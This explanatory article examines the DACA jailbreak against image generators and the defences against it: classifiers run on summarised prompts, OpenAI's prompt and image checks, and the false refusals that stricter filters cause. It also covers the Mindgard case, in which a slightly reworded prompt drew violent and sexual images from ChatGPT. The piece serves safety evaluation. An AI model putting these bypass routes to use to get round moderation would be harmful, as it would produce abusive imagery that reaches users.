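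The researchers summarized every prompt twice, once with BART and once with GPT-4o. The BART version, a small language model, had been trained to summarize chat conversations. They told GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, to restore each prompt to something like its original form. Two classifiers then judged the prompts. One was GPT-4o, given one harmful and one harmless example, and the other was a small classifier they trained on half of the dataset.

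They scored the classifiers mainly by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With the better summarizer in each case, F1 rose from 94% to 98% for the trained classifier and from 49% to 81% for GPT-4o. The second gain looks like a big improvement in catching DACA, but it came entirely from precision. The published percentages imply that about 24 of the 235 test prompts were harmful, which gives these approximate counts:

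| Classifier | Text it judged | Harmful prompts caught, of 24 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Full prompt | 23 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | BART summary | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o summary | 19 | 4 |
| Trained classifier | Full prompt | 22 | 1 |
| Trained classifier | BART summary | 24 | 1 |
| Trained classifier | GPT-4o summary | 24 | 3 |

Without a summary, GPT-4o caught 96% of the harmful prompts, but it also flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones, so only a third of its flags were right. With GPT-4o's summaries, precision rose to 83% and recall fell to 79%.

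Suppose a service received 100,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful. At these rates, GPT-4o would catch 96 of the harmful requests from the full text and wrongly refuse about 22,000 harmless ones. It would catch 79 from the summaries and wrongly refuse about 1,900. Most services would prefer the second result because it has fewer false refusals, even though it lets more harmful prompts through.

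The trained classifier caught only two more harmful prompts from summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was also easy, because the same model had reworded the training and test prompts, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections. The classifier may therefore have learned differences in subject matter that had nothing to do with the disguise.

Summaries also made the trained classifier's decisions easier to explain. Cooper and colleagues used LIME, a method that estimates which words most affected a decision, and had two people rate the explanations for a sample of test prompts. Full prompts were a third of the texts but accounted for 47% of the explanations rated poor.

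### Why the two results don't conflict

Part of the difference may lie in the summaries. An ordinary summary of harmless descriptions is usually harmless. For the surprise party, it might mention people hiding in a living room with balloons, and a ban on parties would still miss it. A model instructed to recover the original request might write "a surprise party", which even a blocklist would catch. But BART wasn't instructed to do this, and its summaries worked about as well as GPT-4o's, so this can't be the whole explanation.

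The difference between the filters probably matters more. Cooper and colleagues gave their classifiers examples of harmful prompts in DACA's style, including dozens for the trained classifier. Deng and Chen tested against a commercial filter that had probably been built without any such examples. Cooper and colleagues didn't send their summaries to an image service, so their results don't contradict the finding that such summaries got past one.

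The two papers also measure different things. Deng and Chen report the share of harmful prompts that pass. By that measure, summarizing made GPT-4o worse, raising the share from about 4% to 21%. The improvement appears only in F1, which also counts false refusals.

Neither result covers a user who sends the description one sentence at a time. Deng and Chen point out that this weakens a defense based on summaries, because the service would have to summarize the whole conversation.

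### Checking the finished picture

A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. Deng and Chen suggested checking pictures with a model that can interpret images, but thought the cost and delay could limit its adoption. DALL·E 3 already had a basic image check when they attacked it, and OpenAI has since built better ones despite the cost. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. The company's recent system cards describe checking the finished image before the user sees it.

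OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes how the layers work together. Text classifiers can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A "safety reasoning model" then checks the prompt and any pictures the user supplied. It also checks the finished picture.

For this card, OpenAI measured how well the prompt check and the image check worked on the same pictures. It wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and had an AI grader judge each result ten times. The grader found 685 rule-breaking pictures among 3,112 in instant mode and 464 among 6,944 in thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws.

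| Share of rule-breaking pictures | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The image check did better than the prompt check in both modes, and by a much wider margin in thinking mode. OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so it produced far fewer harmful ones. Those that remained probably came from prompts whose harm was hard to recognize, which would explain why the prompt check caught fewer than half of them. These are the closest of OpenAI's figures to the situation in a DACA attack, where harmless-looking text produces a harmful picture.

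The prompt check was still useful because, in instant mode, it caught 60 bad pictures that the image check missed. OpenAI doesn't describe those pictures, but a prompt can contain information that the picture lacks. For example, a picture of a man at a desk doesn't show that the user asked for a particular private person by name.

The two checks also tended to miss different pictures, which is why they did so much better together than either did alone. In instant mode, 27 of the 685 got past both, compared with about 20 if the checks' errors had been unrelated. In thinking mode, 58 got past both, compared with an expected 56. Counting every attempt, the harmful-image rate was about 0.9% in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode.

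These results all depend on the grader, which, like the safety reasoning model, is an AI system. If both overlook the same kind of harm, the true miss rate is higher than the reported one.

### The September 2026 figures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, gives results for the whole system instead of for each check. OpenAI again used prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. With Sunburst, one of the release's two image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to an unsafe picture that reached the user. The safeguards therefore blocked 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%, of the results OpenAI counted as unsafe.

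That figure isn't the success rate of the image check, because the blocked group includes requests the system refused before drawing anything, and some of those might have produced a harmless picture. Sunburst's 1.09% is lower than the 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

The safeguards blocked 99% of unsafe results for sexual content, but only about 78% for wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent offenses. In the wrongdoing category, they blocked 10.2% of the prompts and let through unsafe pictures for 2.86%. These percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and 7 unsafe pictures shown. The 78% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 32 cases, but the gap between the two categories is too large to be chance.

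DACA's bypass rates on DALL·E 3 had a similar pattern, so crime may be harder to moderate in general. But OpenAI didn't test DACA separately for either card, so we can't infer from OpenAI's 95% or 78% figure how often the current safeguards would stop the attack. The best evidence on that is still Li and colleagues' small test on GPT-image-2, in which DACA rarely produced an unsafe picture.

The Sunburst figures are one version behind. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version.

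A fixed set of test prompts also can't include attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, October 2026) reported that security researchers could fairly reliably get nude images out of both companies' newer models. In OpenAI's own September test, the safeguards had let through an unsafe image for only about 0.5% of the sexual prompts.

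Other companies' image models have scored lower in outside tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's 99% because the prompts and graders were different.

The two models also failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter a risky prompt and produce a milder image, while Seedream either blocked the request or, when its filter missed the problem, often produced a very harmful image. Altering the prompt gives some protection even when no check flags the request.

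### The cost in false refusals

Making any of these checks stricter also makes it refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI (2025) measured this trade-off in March 2025 for the image generator built into GPT-4o. Letting the chat model refuse requests, on top of the other safeguards, raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the share of harmless requests that the system accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%.

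The extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe outcomes but raised the false refusal rate from 5.9% to 14.4%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. If 1 in 100 were, and the same rates applied, the service would refuse roughly 500 more harmless requests for each unsafe picture it prevented. Everyday requests are probably easier to judge than OpenAI's test prompts, so the real number should be lower, but it could still be large because harmless requests are so much more common.

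OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report a false refusal rate. Their tests use only prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, so a system that refused every request would get a perfect score. The cards therefore don't show how much the low harmful-image rate depends on filters that also block harmless requests.

DACA makes the trade-off worse for a prompt check because its prompts are long, detailed descriptions, which careful users also write. ChatGPT produced similar descriptions when it rewrote users' prompts for DALL·E 3. A filter that treated this style as suspicious would refuse many innocent prompts, much as GPT-4o did with Cooper and colleagues' full-length prompts.

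An image check can relieve some of that pressure, because the service can accept an ambiguous prompt and block the picture only if it breaks a rule. However, the service wastes computation on the pictures it blocks, and image checks also produce some false refusals.

### Disclosure and the vendors' responses

Deng and Chen write that they "responsibly disclosed" their findings to "relevant stakeholders". They don't name the companies or mention a reply, so it's unclear whether OpenAI or Midjourney changed anything because of DACA.

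OpenAI's later safeguards are not evidence that the company responded to DACA. DALL·E 3 already had an image classifier before the first version of the DACA paper appeared. OpenAI's 2026 system cards don't mention the attack. In them, the company traces its current safety system to the launch of GPT-4o's image generator and presents the new safeguards as a response to the risks of more capable models, including more convincing deepfakes.

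OpenAI's handling of a different attack in 2026 is better documented. Mindgard, a British AI security company, slightly changed a prompt that people had been sharing online to make funny pictures. The new version still looked harmless, but ChatGPT responded with sexualized and graphically violent images, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May. Malwarebytes writes that OpenAI had apparently not replied by the time Mindgard published its account in June.

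OpenAI told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards to prevent such images. According to B2B News, the company also said it had acted after hearing of the findings. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* adds that OpenAI relies on automated filters and human oversight, and that its terms prohibit erotica and extreme gore. In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, calls the effort to secure them a "cat-and-mouse game".

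A text check might have missed the problem because the prompt looked harmless, but the gore is visible in the finished images. OpenAI had described a check on finished images in its April card, a month before Mindgard's report. These images still reached the user, so that check either missed them or classified them as acceptable.
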